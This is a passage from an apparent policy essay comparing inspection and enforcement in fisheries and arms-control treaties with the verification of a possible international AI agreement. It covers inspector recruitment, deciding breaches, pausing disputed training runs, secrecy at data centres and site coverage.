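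A common staff depends on members paying for it. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget of 83 million euros, largely because the United States had not paid. The OPCW warned that it might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. A fisheries patrol costs more per inspection than most visits to a building would, but no other member can stop it by withholding money.

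Recruiting inspectors would be harder for an AI agency than for arms control agencies. Inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW, the chemical weapons agency, also normally limits inspectors to seven years. It has struggled to retain their skills, and in 2024 its members agreed to let it rehire former inspectors. An AI agency with the same limit would lose people whom companies already want to hire.

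The MIRI draft requires both sides to approve the inspectors. This would reassure a state that feared spies, but it would also let that state reject anyone known to be thorough. The draft suggests agreeing on lists of inspectors in advance, which would at least prevent a government from starting to object once the 24 hours had begun.

Inspection by rivals also has advantages, especially when there are only two parties. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched what left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither side had much reason to be lenient. In fishing, the inspection records that look most lenient come from states inspecting their own vessels or those of a close partner, which could not happen if two rivals inspected only each other. If the United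 States and China made a two-party AI agreement, mutual inspection might work better than it has in fishing.

### Who decides whether there was a breach

Flag states judge their own vessels, often slowly and without giving other members their reasons. Sudan's national committee on chemical weapons had the same weakness. Other governments had little reason to believe its members, even if they were honest and thorough.

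Delay would do more harm under an AI treaty than it does in fisheries enforcement. A fine for illegal fishing still takes some money from the owner three years later. A banned training run on ten thousand chips might take three days, and its owner could then copy the finished model to other places. Daley argues that a system which detects such a run only afterwards "provides information, not a warning". A flag state's deadline of three working days for a serious violation would be too long, and the two months allowed for a progress report would be even less suitable.

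Giving the decision to a council would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but councils can also be slow. Syria used chemical weapons several times from 2014, but OPCW members did not suspend its voting rights until 2021. A council of rival governments may also divide along political lines, as the South Pacific fisheries organization did when China blocked the blacklisting of its own vessels.

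An AI treaty could partly solve this problem by adapting the Atlantic draft's rule that a vessel must stop fishing after a report of a serious violation. The treaty could require the owner to pause a disputed training run until inspectors had checked it. The owner could save the run's progress and resume later, so a mistaken pause would delay the work without destroying it. The state would still have to enforce the pause, and a commercial rival might have an incentive to provoke one.

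Daley suggests agreeing in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences, starting with more inspections or a loss of market access. Fisheries commissions have defined breaches fairly well by listing serious violations. They have done much less to set the consequences in advance, and most of their delays and disagreements begin there.

### Why a data centre is harder to inspect

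A patrol ship can reach a fishing vessel on the high seas without anyone's permission, whereas inspectors travelling to a data centre need visas, a point of entry and probably cooperation from the local police.

States neglect these practical matters even when a treaty requires them. By May 2025, 51 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 members had not designated an entry point for inspectors, and 107 had no radio frequencies on record for an inspection team to use, according to the OPCW. About a quarter either offered visas valid for a year or less or had not given adequate information about them. An AI agency would struggle to reach a site within 24 hours if its inspectors first had to arrange visas.

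Boardings and AI challenge inspections differ less in law than in practice, because both can rest on consent. A flag state consents to the boarding of its vessels, and a government can likewise consent to inspections on its territory, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention already have. Persuading a government to consent is harder than finding a legal basis, because the AI site is so valuable.

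Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to inspecting AI data centres than to boarding fishing vessels. An inspector who opens a longliner's freezer may learn where the crew has been fishing, which a competitor might like to know. An inspector in an AI data centre might learn how a company trains its best model, how quickly the country could expand its computing power or which buildings serve its intelligence agencies. A strict inspection rule can therefore keep out the states whose membership matters most. According to Stricker, Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention but never ratified it, partly because a challenge inspection might have reached its nuclear facilities.

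Managed access would help, as would the privacy-preserving hardware that Harack and colleagues propose. Daley is more cautious, because even limited data may reveal a lot once another state's AI systems combine it with satellite images, hiring records and power-use data. A state that fears this will restrict access, and its rival will become more suspicious and demand more, so better monitoring may make agreement harder. Daley proposes letting the inspected side check exactly what inspectors collected and kept. Fisheries schemes have a simple version of this, since the master may accompany the inspectors, film them and receive a copy of their report.

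The largest AI data centres are easier to cover than the tuna vessels of the western and central Pacific, because there are far fewer of them and they do not move. Inspectors could probably visit each one several times a year, as they do with the small fleet off Newfoundland, or even keep staff on site permanently. But this applies only to known sites. With a limit of 16 chips outside monitored facilities, an illegal cluster could fit in a small room. Harack and colleagues also assume that developers will be able to spread training across many smaller data centres with little loss of efficiency, which would greatly increase the number of places worth checking.

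AI inspectors may also have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out. That is a less definite question than whether a net's mesh is too small or a chemical is present. The MIRI draft mostly avoids it by limiting the amount of computation, which inspectors can measure. But better algorithms could make a permitted run as dangerous as a banned one, and negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit.

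Fishing treaties can tolerate much more cheating than AI treaties can. A tuna stock can survive some illegal fishing, so a commission may accept boarding 4 per cent of vessels a year if most of the others comply. The MIRI draft is meant to prevent even one project from producing a superintelligent AI. Random checks at the Pacific rate would be nearly useless for that purpose, so inspectors would have to watch every known large site more or less continuously.
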